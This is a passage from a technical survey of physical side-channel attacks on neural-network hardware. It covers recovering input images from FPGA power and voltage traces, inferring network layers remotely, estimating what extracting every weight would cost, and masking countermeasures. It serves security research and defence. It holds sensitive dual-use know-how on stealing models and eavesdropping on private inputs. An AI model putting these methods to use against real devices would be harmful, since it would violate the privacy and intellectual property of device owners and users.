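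Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, object that these assumptions contradict each other. They argue that extracting the weights requires control of the inputs, and that an attacker who controls the inputs has no need to recover them. This is a good objection if there is only one device. But someone who buys a camera can extract the weights from their own copy and use them against another customer's camera if both run the same network. A more practical difficulty is the cutting, since the attacker has to find each multiplication to within a clock cycle.

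### An image from a line buffer

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, recovered images from an FPGA without knowing the weights. They ran a binarized CNN on a SAKURA-G board with a Spartan-6 chip and measured power consumption during the first convolution layer, which processes the image directly.

The circuit uses a line buffer, a common structure in image-processing hardware. For a 3×3 kernel, it holds the latest three rows of the image in a chain of registers. Each clock cycle, one new pixel enters and the others shift by one place. The convolution unit combines the nine pixels in a 3×3 window with the kernel's weights. In simulations, this unit used more than 80% of the line buffer's power, so the attacker can use the measured power as a rough indicator of the window's contents.

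When the window slides across a plain background, the pixels it holds don't change, so few bits flip and the power draw is low. Wei and colleagues first corrected for power carrying over from one clock cycle into the next, by fitting a capacitor's charging and discharging curve to every cycle and subtracting its tail. They then counted how many cycles fell at each power level and set a threshold where the count dropped most steeply. Marking the pixels below the threshold as background left a silhouette of the digit. The attack needs one trace and no profiling, though the attacker must know the image size and the layer's dimensions.

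To judge the results, they gave 500 silhouettes to a separate network that recognises intact MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 81.6% of them when the target used a 3×3 kernel and 64.6% when it used a 5×5 kernel. A larger window starts overlapping the digit sooner and stops later, so the silhouette is thicker than the original, which makes a 1, for instance, look like an 8.

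Wei and colleagues also report that 86.2% of pixels in the silhouettes were correct for the 3×3 kernel. Pixel accuracy is a weak measure of how well the attack worked, because most of an MNIST image is background. When they raised the threshold well past its best value, recognition fell sharply but pixel accuracy was still 83.3%.

The second attack recovers pixel values and requires profiling. The attacker runs known images on the target beforehand and stores the power of each clock cycle with the pixels involved. With a 3×3 kernel, each cycle involves 12 pixels, nine in the new window and three that have just left it. To recover an unknown image, the attacker looks up stored cycles with similar power, because trying every combination of 12 pixel values would take about 8 × 10²⁸ guesses.

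A single power reading would match too many stored cycles. But the accelerator applies its kernels to the same image one after another, so Wei and colleagues used the readings from nine kernels as a fingerprint of each patch. This still left over a thousand candidates per patch on average. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they chose candidates that agreed on the shared pixels.

They built the template from 300 images and tested it on 200 others. The separate network recognised 89.8% of the recovered digits for the 3×3 kernel and 79% for the 5×5 kernel. When they averaged all the candidates for each pixel and skipped the check for agreement, recognition dropped to 15% and 10%.

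These attacks need good measurements from the chip's power supply. Wei and colleagues imagined the attacker as an insider at the company that hosts or designs the accelerator, who could attach an oscilloscope or hide a measuring circuit in the hardware.

### A voltage sensor built from ordinary logic

An attacker may be able to take side-channel measurements of an FPGA without touching the hardware. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, and researchers have proposed letting several customers share a chip, each with a region for their own circuit. This multi-tenant design keeps the customers' data separate, but all the regions draw current from one power distribution network.

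When one tenant's circuit becomes busy, the supply voltage dips by

V = I·R + L·(dI/dt)

where I is the current, R the network's resistance and L its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current. Logic runs more slowly at a lower voltage. Another tenant can therefore detect the dip by timing a circuit of their own.

The usual sensor is a time-to-digital converter (TDC). It sends the edge of a clock signal down a chain of identical elements and records how many the signal has passed when the next clock edge arrives. The lower the voltage, the fewer elements the signal passes. In *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020) built a chain of 256 elements from the carry logic that FPGAs provide for fast addition. Each element delayed the signal by 5 to 25 picoseconds, depending on the chip. An adjustable delay in front of the chain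 keeps the reading away from either end of the chain, and the attacker has to calibrate this delay for each chip and again after a large change in temperature.

A ring oscillator is a simpler sensor, made of a loop of inverters whose switching speed depends on the voltage. But it has to run for a long time to give a precise reading, so it misses changes that last only one clock cycle. Other researchers had already used on-chip sensors to extract cryptographic keys from neighbouring circuits.

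Such a sensor could also be present on a chip that isn't shared with a stranger. FPGA designers often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other companies, and Moini and colleagues note that one of these could contain a hidden sensor.

### Pictures from a neighbouring circuit

Moini and colleagues adapted the silhouette attack to a TDC. Their target, a BNN that classifies MNIST digits, used the same kind of line buffer. The TDC took one reading per clock cycle while the accelerator applied its first kernel. They averaged the readings over many runs with the same image, filtered out slow drifts in voltage, applied a threshold and denoised the result.

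They tried this on four boards. One was a ChipWhisperer, which is made for side-channel research, with the capacitors that normally smooth the supply voltage removed. The other three, a ZCU104, a VCU118 and the FPGA in an Amazon F1 cloud server, were unmodified. They scored each recovered image by the correlation between its pixels and those of the original, where 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the scores for one handwritten 6 after denoising.

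| Board | Runs averaged | Sensor next to the accelerator | Sensor far from the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | 3,000 | 0.791 | 0.655 |
| VCU118 | 3,000 | 0.738 | 0.697 |
| Amazon F1 | 6,000 | 0.716 | 0.547 |

Placing the sensor close to the victim helps but isn't essential. The image remained recognisable when the sensor was on the opposite side of the ZCU104's chip. The largest loss was on the Amazon server, whose FPGA consists of three separate pieces of silicon. There, the distant sensor was on a different piece from the accelerator, and the accelerator shared its piece with some of Amazon's control circuitry.

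An attacker can also strengthen the signal. On the VCU118, Moini and colleagues added 50,000 ring oscillators that only drew current. This strained the power network, and the recovered images became visibly clearer.

The need for repetition is a more serious limit than distance. On the ZCU104, a recognisable image took about 200 runs. Moini and colleagues justify this by saying that a victim often submits the same image repeatedly, as in the processing of surveillance video. Horváth and colleagues use the same example to argue the opposite. An experiment by Moini and colleagues partly resolves this disagreement. They recorded 6,000 slightly different versions of the digit once each, flipping the lowest bit of every pixel with a fixed probability to imitate camera noise. At probabilities of 20% to 80%, the score on the ZCU104 fell from 0.83 to between 0.75 and 0.80. The attack can therefore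 tolerate camera noise in a motionless scene, but the experiment didn't test movement.

The cloud experiment also only approximated an FPGA shared between customers. Amazon assigned each F1 FPGA to a single customer at a time, so the researchers placed both the victim and the sensor on the chip themselves. Liu and colleagues regard the need for a shared chip as a general weakness of attacks with on-chip sensors, since a cloud provider can stop them by giving each customer a separate FPGA.

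### Layers from a neighbouring circuit

A network's structure is easier to recover from inside the chip than its inputs, because the structure stays the same in every run. Two groups recovered structure layer by layer in 2021. Tian and colleagues used a TDC on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, an open-source design, and told layer settings apart by the shape of the voltage trace. Zhang and colleagues used ring oscillators to recover layers.

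In *MERCURY*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) aimed to read a whole network from one trace without manual analysis. Their target was NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, running on an FPGA. It is harder to attack than a simple research circuit because it loads the settings for the next layer while computing the current one. The trace also contains activity from the processor that controls it.

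They generated 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers and ran them next to a TDC on a ZC706 board. They then trained a neural network to turn a voltage trace into a list of layers, much as speech recognition turns sound into words. The labels distinguish 12 kinds of convolution layer by kernel size and number of output channels, but pooling and fully connected layers have only one label each, so the list omits their sizes.

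The error rate is the number of corrections needed to turn the predicted list into the true one, divided by the true list's length. On test traces recorded with MNIST images, the better of two models had an error rate of 2%, or about one mistake in every five ten-layer networks. With CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the better result was 15%. *MERCURY* claims an error rate below 1% in its abstract, which neither test result supports. The test may also have been easier than it sounds. Yan and colleagues describe collecting both training and test traces for each network, so the training data apparently included the same designs the models had to identify.

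Yan and colleagues also moved the sensor after training, since a cloud provider would normally decide where a tenant's circuit goes. The error rate rose from 14% to between 25% and 51%, depending on the position. Adding some training traces from every position lowered it to between 15% and 23%. One of their models also indicates which parts of the trace it relies on most, and these were near the beginning. They suspect that much of the leakage comes from transferring layer settings to the accelerator before the computation starts.

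*MERCURY* doesn't recover weights, and Yan and colleagues list no earlier remote FPGA attack that did. One likely reason is that a TDC responds to activity across the chip, so a tenant can't narrow the measurement to a few multipliers, which Brosch and colleagues recommended doing with a small probe.

Meyers's 2026 thesis reports the widest range of results from on-chip sensors. It describes recovering a circuit's folding (how its neurons share hardware) and reconstructing images and sound from voltage fluctuations. According to the abstract, the attacks also work under changing operating conditions and on other chips. Meyers reconstructed the images and sound with generative models, which are neural networks trained to produce a picture or recording from a trace. This method needs no hand-set threshold, but the attacker must first collect traces with known inputs.

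The thesis also describes an attack in which someone who controls the training adjusts the weights so that power consumption depends more strongly on the network's output. An observer can then read the output from the voltage, without any change to the hardware.

### Inferring only what the input shows

An attacker may need only one attribute of an input image, such as whether a scan shows a particular disease. That attribute can be more valuable than the scan itself, and guessing it is easier than reconstructing every pixel.

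Horváth and colleagues tested this on a ZCU104 running a network that classifies MNIST digits. They recorded the chip's electromagnetic emission and used 90% of the traces to train and validate a type of classifier developed to recognise speakers by their voices. It correctly identified the digit in 88.60% of the remaining 1,000 traces, recognising 125 of 127 ones but only 70 of 89 fives. The attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture. The traces looked the same to the eye for every digit, so SPA would have failed.

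Liu and colleagues extended the approach to more networks and to ordinary photographs. Their targets were the ZCU104's commercial accelerator, whose design is secret, and a Raspberry Pi 3B, which ran the network on its processor under Linux. They placed a probe over a capacitor on each board and recorded one trace per image, without averaging or aligning the traces. All the image collections have ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. One of them, ImageNet-10, consists of photographs from the larger ImageNet collection.

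| Device | Network under attack | Images | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | MLP | MNIST | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| ZCU104 | MLP | CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| ZCU104 | Three-layer CNN | MNIST | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| ZCU104 | LeNet-5 | MNIST | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| ZCU104 | ResNet-18 | MNIST | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| ZCU104 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| ZCU104 | SqueezeNet | ImageNet-10 | 58.1% | 64.5% |
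| Raspberry Pi 3B | LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% |

In four of the eight cases, the attack identified the class more often than the network under attack did. This is possible in principle, because the trace depends on the image as well as on the network's answer. But the Raspberry Pi result is surprising, because the attack reaches 96.3% accuracy from a noisy signal while LeNet-5 reaches 72.4% from the actual pixels. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that nothing else differed between the classes, such as the chip's temperature or the order of the recordings, because the attack's classifier would learn that too.

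The attack takes a lot of preparation. Profiling lasted 2 to 30 hours for each combination of network and images, and the attacker needs a device very similar to the victim's. Choudary and Kuhn's warning about profiling and attacking the same device also applies here. On the Raspberry Pi, Liu and colleagues also reduced the processor's clock speed to suit their oscilloscope and had the board send a signal to time each recording.

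The attack could target a phone. The attacker would profile a similar phone, then hide an antenna near the locked target while the target labels its stored photographs. In a first test with a language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, the emission revealed the number of tokens in the answer and differed between tokens.

### Plain backgrounds and small pictures

Most of these experiments use MNIST, which suits them unusually well because its digits are light strokes on a background where every pixel is exactly zero. Moini and colleagues raised all the background pixels of their handwritten 6 from 0 to 1, on a scale that goes up to 255. A person couldn't see the change, but the score on the ZCU104 fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Raising the background further, to 50, made little difference. The attack evidently benefits from zeros in particular, which cause little activity in the adders, though it still works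 to some extent on any uniform background.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the silhouette attack can fail when the background varies from pixel to pixel, because few clock cycles are then quiet and there may be no clear threshold. Moini and colleagues recovered the outline of a coat or a dress from greyscale pictures of clothing, but not the texture of the fabric.

Some private images, including many medical scans, have plain backgrounds. Wei and colleagues recovered one mammogram, reduced to 168×84 pixels, using the template they had built from MNIST digits. The shape of the breast was clear, and the tissue gradually lightened towards the centre, as in the original. They gave no score for this image. An eavesdropper could tell which part of the body the scan showed, but finding a tumour would take much finer detail.

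Colour images are also harder to recover because the accelerator processes the red, green and blue channels in three line buffers at once, so the power in one clock cycle depends on 36 pixel values instead of 12. A template also works only if it contains patches similar to those in the target image. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so 300 images supply most of the patches an attacker will meet, but photographs vary far more. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, also contains 150,528 values, compared with 784 in an MNIST digit.

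Generative models can hide these problems. A model trained only on digits tends to draw a convincing digit even when the trace contains little information about the strokes, so its pictures may make the measurement seem more informative than it was. Liu and colleagues had difficulty reproducing one such attack, published in 2023 by a group that included Meyers, on images more complicated than MNIST's. The model suffered from mode collapse, meaning it produced only a narrow range of pictures. The attack also relied on averaged traces, so it needed the same input more than once.

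## From single weights to a working copy: yield and cost on each platform

Most attacks recover only a handful of weights, so they show that a chip leaks but not how much effort a complete copy would take. The table lists the main DPA results. The earliest are from *CSI NN*, which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) first circulated as *CSI Neural Network*.

| Source and chip | Network or circuit | Number format | Weights recovered | Traces from the target | What the attacker knows |
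|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues, ATmega328P microcontroller | MLP | 32-bit float | Single weights, to about 0.01 | 1,000 | Inputs |
| Batina and colleagues, Cortex-M3 microcontroller | MLP, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 32-bit float | About 279,000, judged by the copy's accuracy | About twice as many per weight | Inputs |
| Batina and colleagues, Cortex-M3 | CNN, seven layers | 8-bit | All, judged by the copy's accuracy | 10,000 to 50,000 | Inputs |
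| Joud and colleagues, Cortex-M7 microcontroller | MLP | 32-bit float | Single weights, without their signs | Each an average of 50 runs | Inputs, architecture |
| Dubey and colleagues, Kintex-7 FPGA | BNN | 1-bit | 4 shown | 45,000 | Inputs, architecture, circuit |
| Yoshida and colleagues, Spartan-3A FPGA | 3×3 wavefront array | 8-bit integer | 9 of 9 | 20,000 | Inputs, circuit |
| Yoshida and colleagues, Spartan-3A | 3×3 TPU-type array | 8-bit integer | 6 of 9 | 50,000 | Inputs, circuit |
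| Li and colleagues, Spartan-6 FPGA | One column of three units | 8-bit integer | 3 of 3 | 20,000 | Inputs, circuit |
| Li and colleagues, Spartan-6 | 3×3 TPU-type array | 8-bit integer | 9 of 9 | 40,000 | Inputs, circuit, a second board |
| Brosch and colleagues, Artix-7 FPGA | One multiplication unit | 8-bit integer | 2 of 2 | 20,000 | Inputs, circuit |
| Brosch and colleagues, Artix-7 | Eight units sharing an input | 8-bit integer | None | 100,000 | Inputs, circuit |
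| Horváth and colleagues, Jetson Nano GPU | EfficientNet-B0, first two layers | 16-bit float | 9,564 listed | Up to 20 million | Inputs, architecture, a second device |
| Horváth and colleagues, Jetson Orin Nano GPU | EfficientNet-B0, first layer | 8-bit integer | 316 listed | Up to 3 million | Inputs, architecture, a second device |
| *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano with Tensor Cores | CNN, first of two layers | 8-bit integer | 288 of 288 | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Architecture; chooses the inputs |

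### Why the trace counts don't rank the chips

For 8-bit weights, the attacks took 10,000 to 50,000 traces on the Cortex-M3, 20,000 on a single FPGA column and an average of 300,000 on the Jetson Orin Nano. The largest count is about 30 times the smallest, and other differences between the studies could explain some of that gap. Across the whole table, GPU attacks took up to 20,000 times as many traces as microcontroller attacks, but part of that difference comes from the number format and the size of the search.

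A trace can record one run of the network or average many. Joud and colleagues averaged 50 runs into each trace, so 1,000 of their traces take 50,000 runs. For one of the larger networks in *CSI NN*, Batina and colleagues averaged ten runs per trace. Each trace took just over a second to record, although the network itself ran in under ten milliseconds. Li and colleagues used one computation per trace. Comparing attacks by total runs would be fairer than comparing them by traces, but papers rarely report that number.

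Clock speed also matters. Li and colleagues ran their FPGA at 1.5 MHz because of their oscilloscope's limits, which gave them about 333 samples per clock cycle, compared with about 11 on the Jetson Nano. The comparison table in *BarraCUDA*, by Horváth and colleagues, lists Li's experiment at 25 MHz, but in the original paper that number describes a filter applied to the traces. The same table lists Gongye and colleagues' attack on the AMD accelerator at 320 MHz. The FPGA results therefore cover a more than 200-fold range of clock speeds, and the lowest trace counts come from the slow end of that range.

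If the inputs are random and known, an attacker can use one set of traces to recover many weights. The set has to be large enough for the weight that needs the most traces, so dividing traces by weights isn't a useful measure. On the Orin Nano, the average weight took 300,000 traces, but Horváth and colleagues give a maximum of 3 million, and an attacker who wants the whole layer has to plan for that maximum.

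On the Orin Nano, an attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of every four to zero, which isolates one weight in each group of four. Four sets of traces should therefore cover a whole layer. In *BarraCUDA*, attacking one weight of a fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons takes 300,000 traces. Four such sets, about 1.2 million traces, would cover all 401,408 weights, at about three traces per weight.

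Researchers also use different stopping criteria. Li and colleagues added traces in steps of 10,000 until the right combination ranked first, Dubey and colleagues continued until they reached 99.99% confidence, and Batina and colleagues accepted a guess within 0.01 of the true weight. The choice matters more for larger networks. At a success rate of 99.99% per weight, a copy of the 279,000-weight digit recogniser would still contain about 28 wrong weights.

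The safest comparisons are within a single study, such as Li's and Brosch's experiments with different numbers of parallel units on one chip. The table has no such comparison between FPGAs and GPUs, because no study ran the same network in the same number format on both.

### What an error in one layer does to the next

In their survey, Horváth and colleagues observe that most studies recover only a single 3×3 kernel. They doubt that the method extends to deeper networks, because the attacker has to compute each later layer's inputs from weights that may be slightly wrong.

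Their example is MobileNet, a compact CNN for phones and similar devices. Suppose that each value computed from the recovered first layer has a random error with mean zero and variance σ². A value in the second layer depends on 27 of these, according to the survey. The variances of independent errors add up, so the new error has a variance of about 27σ², and its typical size is √27, or 5.2, times as large. (The survey describes the 27 as first-layer kernels. MobileNet has 32 of those, so the number may really refer to the 3 × 3 × 3 weights in each one.)

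This calculation probably overstates the problem, because the values grow along with their errors. If 27 independent values each have variance s², their sum has variance 27s², and the error remains the same fraction of the total. However, each layer's imperfect weights add new error, which does accumulate. If every layer adds an independent error of 1%, the total after 25 layers is about 5%, since √25 is 5. By contrast, if the relative error grew 5.2-fold per layer, an error of 1% would exceed 100% after three more layers.

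Errors also make the attack itself harder. In a 32-bit floating-point network, an error of one part in 256 leaves only about the first eight of the 23 mantissa bits predictable. The attacker's predicted Hamming distances then miss many of the bits that flip, so the right guess gets a lower correlation and the second layer takes more traces than the first. Integer networks may be less affected, because they round each layer's outputs to a few bits, which can remove a small error. The attacker can also use the drop in correlation to detect that an earlier weight is wrong. Yoshida and colleagues' chain CPA works on this principle within a single sum.

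### What the simulation measured

To simulate the effect of errors on a finished copy, Horváth and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how many test images each altered network classified correctly and plotted this against the Pearson correlation between the original and altered weights.

MobileNet needed a correlation above 0.9994 to keep its accuracy above 77.80%. DenseNet-121 needed only about 0.997 for 80%, although it has 121 layers and MobileNet has 27. Among the ResNets, deeper networks were more fragile, so depth matters within a family, but architecture can matter more.

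A correlation of 0.9994 sounds nearly perfect, but it allows a noticeable amount of noise. If the noise is independent of the weights and its standard deviation is a fraction v of theirs, then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + v²)

By this formula, 0.9994 corresponds to noise of about 3.5% of the weights' spread, and 0.997 to about 7.8%.

The simulation adds noise directly to the weights instead of running DPA on a second layer using flawed results from the first, so it doesn't test the argument about propagation during an attack. A real attacker might do worse in each successive layer, or give up. The thresholds describe how much inaccuracy a complete copy can tolerate, however the attacker obtained the copy.

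Gaussian noise shifts every weight slightly, which is a reasonable model of floating-point attacks such as the one on the Jetson Nano, where a value close to the true weight can rank first. But on most of the FPGAs and on the Orin Nano, the weights are 8-bit integers, and DPA recovers each one either exactly or wrongly. If a fraction q of the weights is wrong, and the wrong values have the same spread as the right ones but are otherwise unrelated to them, the correlation is 1 − q. A correlation of 0.9994 then means six wrong weights in 10,000. It isn't obvious whether a few badly wrong weights do more or less damage than a slight shift in all of them.

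Errors in real attacks aren't random either. Yoshida and colleagues' attack twice returned a set of three weights at a quarter of their true size. Scaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so such a set still scores a perfect 1 even though its weighted sum is a quarter of the correct value.

### Where the 99.75% comes from

Horváth and colleagues conclude that current attacks can't recover MobileNet accurately, because that requires an "extraction accuracy" of 99.94% and the best so far is 99.75%. They cite no source for the 99.75%. It most likely comes from *CSI NN*, where the recovered weights of the digit recogniser were off by 0.0025 on average, because 1 − 0.0025 = 0.9975, or 99.75%.

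If that is the origin, the comparison doesn't work, because 99.94% is a correlation and 0.0025 is an absolute error, and whether that error is large depends on the size of the weights. The error may not reflect the quality of the measurements either. Batina and colleagues tested values 0.01 apart, so choosing the closest value every time would still be expected to give an average error of 0.0025.

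Such rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0029. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula above gives a correlation of about 0.998, which is too low for MobileNet. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives 0.9999, which is enough. The threshold is about 0.083. Below it, an attacker could test values 0.001 apart, which takes ten times as many guesses and cuts the rounding error to a tenth, provided the traces are good enough to distinguish values that close together.

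The simulation is useful evidence that some networks need fairly precise weights. It doesn't establish that DPA can't supply them.

### Exact, approximate and repaired copies

How good a copy has to be depends on what it's for. An attacker who wants to sell a rival product needs a copy about as accurate as the original. One looking for inputs that fool the original would prefer a copy that makes the same mistakes, though Horváth and colleagues expect imprecise weights to be nearly as useful as exact ones for this.

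An attacker can copy a small network almost exactly without a side channel. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports copying a network with 4,000 parameters from its inputs and outputs alone, with a worst-case error of 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴, or less than a trillionth. The copied digit recogniser from *CSI NN* is much less exact, but it classifies almost as well as the original.

Potluri and Koushanfar list the trade-off between effort and accuracy as an open problem. They point to AppSAT, which works out the function of deliberately disguised logic circuits step by step and can return an approximate answer if time runs out. They know of no equivalent for neural networks. They think an attacker with such a method would be more dangerous than one who insists on exact values, because the attacker could learn something even from a hard target. A DPA attack might recover all the weights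 on a coarse grid, then refine only the layers that affect accuracy most.

An attacker could also repair a damaged copy by training it further. The simulation measured accuracy immediately after adding the noise, so its thresholds apply to unrepaired copies. An attacker who can query the target could use its answers to label their own images for training, and would start from weights that are already almost right. Horváth and colleagues mention that an attacker can train a stolen model further on their own data, but they didn't test how much accuracy this would restore or how many images it would take. If a few thousand images were enough, the difference between correlations of 0.998 and 0.9994 would hardly matter to a thief who only wants a working product. It would matter more to one who wants to reproduce the original's mistakes, since training may replace them with different ones.

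### Recording once, computing for every weight

Horváth and colleagues estimate that the measurement and analysis work DPA requires both grow in proportion to the number of weights. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion and consider linear growth unavoidable for query-only attacks as well. Measurement work grows because more weights make each trace longer, though they don't necessarily require more traces, while analysis work grows because the analysis has to be repeated for each weight.

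*BarraCUDA* gives the clearest figures. Horváth and colleagues spent ten days recording traces on the Jetson Nano and one to two days aligning them. Each 16-bit weight then took six minutes to compute. At that rate, the 9,564 parameters in their summary would take 40 days on one machine. All 5.3 million parameters of EfficientNet-B0 would take about 60 years on one machine, or 22 days on 1,000 machines.

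An attacker can recover different kernels in a layer on different machines, but must recover the weights within each kernel in order and finish each layer before starting the next. At five minutes per 8-bit weight, one machine would need almost four years to recover the 401,408 weights in the fully connected layer. With one machine for each of the layer's 512 neurons, recovery would take less than three days.

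Attacking an 8-bit weight takes five minutes, nearly as long as attacking a 16-bit weight, even though it requires about 900 times fewer predictions. An 8-bit weight has 256 candidates instead of 35,330 and needs at most 3 million traces instead of 20 million. Loading the traces may take most of the time. If so, a program that attacked many weights in one pass could be much faster. This applies only to weights the attacker can isolate, not to the groups of four in the deeper layers of an 8-bit network.

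Recording also takes more storage or time as the network grows. A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano has 400,000 samples, so at one byte per sample, 20 million traces fill eight terabytes. The attacker has to keep them after recovering the first weight, because predicting the effect of the second requires the first. The analysis in *BarraCUDA* uses only 32 samples around each weight, but keeping just those for 5.3 million weights would still take about 3.4 petabytes. Recording a layer or two at a time, as Batina and colleagues did on the Cortex-M3, keeps the storage manageable, but the recording time then grows with depth. At ten days per layer, a 50-layer network would take 500 days on one device.

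The attacker also has to find out when each weight leaks. In the revised version of *BarraCUDA*, Horváth and colleagues used about 30,000 traces to test the first weight. At 17 traces a second, that takes about half an hour, and repeating it for millions of weights would take longer than the rest of the attack. Because the GPU repeats the same loop, an attacker could probably work out most of the times from a few measured ones.

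Attacking a microcontroller at this scale takes much less computation. Testing 500 guesses against 2,000 traces for each of the digit recogniser's 279,000 weights takes about 280 billion predictions. A single 16-bit weight on the Jetson Nano takes about 700 billion.

The microcontroller attack can also reuse predictions. It targets the product of a single input and weight, so one list of predictions works for every neuron that receives that input. This is presumably why Batina and colleagues put the total at no more than 2·N·n·2ᵈ correlations for a network with N layers of up to n neurons and d-bit guesses. This limit depends on the width of the layers rather than the number of connections between them, though each correlation has to cover a trace that gets longer with every connection. Attacks on partial sums can't share predictions this way because the sums differ from neuron to neuron.

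### Whole networks so far

The best-documented claims of complete copies come from microcontrollers: the three networks in *CSI NN*, Maji and colleagues' two-layer perceptron, and the largest, a 1.7-million-parameter MLP in the 2024 divide-and-conquer attack. On FPGAs, researchers have extracted layers beyond the first mainly in binarized networks. On GPUs, extracting every layer was still an open problem in 2026, according to *Kraken*.

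Qaiss and colleagues hold that nobody has yet copied a whole network of realistic complexity from an edge device. This is compatible with the 2024 result if an MLP is too simple to count as realistic. It is harder to reconcile with the CNN in *CSI NN*, which has seven layers, including three convolutions.

The 2024 attack did not rely on guessing weights one by one. A similar method for GPUs would avoid the 60 years of computation, but the attacker would have to observe the activity of individual neurons, which is the difficult part on a parallel chip.

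## Countermeasures and what they cost

DPA works because the attacker can predict a value inside the chip and the chip's power draw depends on that value. Masking mixes each sensitive value with random numbers, so the attacker can no longer predict what the chip handles. Balanced logic makes a circuit draw the same power whatever the data. Shuffling, random delays and added noise leave the link between power and data in place but make it harder to find in a trace. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025) note in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* that masking acts at the level of the algorithm, balanced logic at the level of the gates, and noise injection at the level of the circuit.

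### Two random shares

Suppose a chip processes the number 6, which is 0110 in binary. It generates a random number, say 0011, and combines the two with XOR, which outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. The result is 0101. The chip then works with the two shares, 0011 and 0101, and never with 0110. Because the random number is new in every run, each share is equally likely to be any of the 16 possible values, whatever the secret is, so an attacker who guesses the right weight still can't predict either share.

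For weighted sums, it is easier to split each input x by subtraction, into r and x − r:

Σ wᵢxᵢ = Σ wᵢrᵢ + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

The chip computes the two sums on the right separately, so no register holds the ordinary partial sum. This takes twice the arithmetic and a steady supply of random numbers.

### Signs and carries

Most ciphers use arithmetic that wraps around. With 8-bit numbers, 100 − 170 becomes 186, and a share made this way reveals nothing about the original value. A neural network uses ordinary subtraction, which gives −70, and the sign leaks information about the pixel. If a pixel and the random number subtracted from it both lie between 0 and 255, the result is positive about 75% of the time for pixels above 128, but only 25% of the time for pixels below 128.

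The carries in an addition cause a different problem. XOR is easy to mask because the chip can process each share by itself. A carry depends on whether two bits are both 1, which is an AND, and an AND mixes the shares:

(a₀ ⊕ a₁)·(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The circuit must never combine a₀b₀ with a₀b₁ alone, because the result is a₀·b, which contains the unmasked bit b. A fresh random bit prevents this if it arrives in time. In a real circuit, signals arrive at slightly different moments, so a gate can briefly output a₀·b, an effect known as a glitch. Designers reduce glitches by placing registers in front of the gates so that the signals arrive together. Ciphers also contain some ANDs, but a neural network performs an addition for every weight, and each binary digit of an addition needs three masked ANDs.

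Activation functions are hard to mask for the same reason. ReLU depends on whether a neuron's total is positive, but a masked chip holds that total only as two shares, which it must not add together.

### *MaskedNet* before and after

Dubey and colleagues built their *MaskedNet* defence for the binarized digit recogniser they had attacked. The adder tree processes one set of shares, then the other. Balanced logic hides the sign bit. Each gate is paired with one that gives the opposite output, and both return to zero before every calculation, so exactly one of the pair switches each time. The circuit finds the sign of a neuron's total by passing a masked carry through a chain of 19 small lookup tables.

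The last layer finds the highest of ten scores, each split into two shares. To check whether one score, a₁ + a₂, is at least as high as another, b₁ + b₂, the circuit tests whether a₁ − b₂ ≥ b₁ − a₂. This is equivalent to comparing the sums directly, but it never adds two shares of the same score.

Dubey and colleagues attacked this circuit with its random number generators switched off, then on. With the generators off, they needed only 200 traces, possibly because this attack targeted the activation function instead of the adder tree. With the generators on, the same attacks failed even with 100,000 traces. That is a modest margin for the adder tree, since 45,000 traces were enough to break the unprotected version.

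A second-order attack, which uses the leakage from both shares together, succeeded against the activation function after about 3,700 traces. It works because masking equalises the average power but not its spread. If a secret bit is 0, its two shares are both 0 or both 1, so the chip handles either zero or two 1s. If the secret bit is 1, the chip always handles one. The average is one in both cases. An attacker who subtracts the average from each trace and squares the result gets 1 for a secret 0 and 0 for a secret 1, and can then use correlation as before.

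Dubey and colleagues reply that they designed *MaskedNet* only against first-order attacks, that a designer can add more shares, and that their test board had unusually little noise. Noise hinders a second-order attack more than an ordinary one, because squaring a trace also squares its noise. When noise dominates, doubling it makes an ordinary attack need about four times as many traces and a second-order attack about 16 times as many. The attacker also cannot average repeated runs first, as Joud and colleagues did on their microcontroller, because averaging removes the spread that the attack relies on.

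The balanced logic was also imperfect. A statistical test could tell positive from negative sign bits after 40,000 traces.

### Masking every gate

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), by the same researchers, drops balanced logic and masks every operation with XOR shares. Its single adder takes 100 clock cycles to add two masked 20-bit numbers. Waiting for each result would have slowed the network about a hundredfold, so the circuit works on 101 neurons in rotation. The registers and control logic for those 101 running totals account for about two thirds of the extra hardware, far more than the masked adder.

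Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *ModuloNET*, changed the network instead. They trained it to use arithmetic that wraps around, as in a cipher. This removed the sign bit that could leak and let them return to the more efficient subtraction shares for the sums. Accuracy fell from 99.04% to 98.77% on handwritten digits and from 88.60% to 87.83% on small colour photographs.

The table lists the resources each design uses, from the unprotected version to the masked one. Lookup tables and flip-flops (one-bit registers) are the basic building blocks of an FPGA.

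| Design | Clock cycles per image | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Traces without a first-order leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet*, MLP | 3,192 to 7,248 | 20,296 to 55,508 | 18,733 to 33,290 | 100,000, except for the sign bit |
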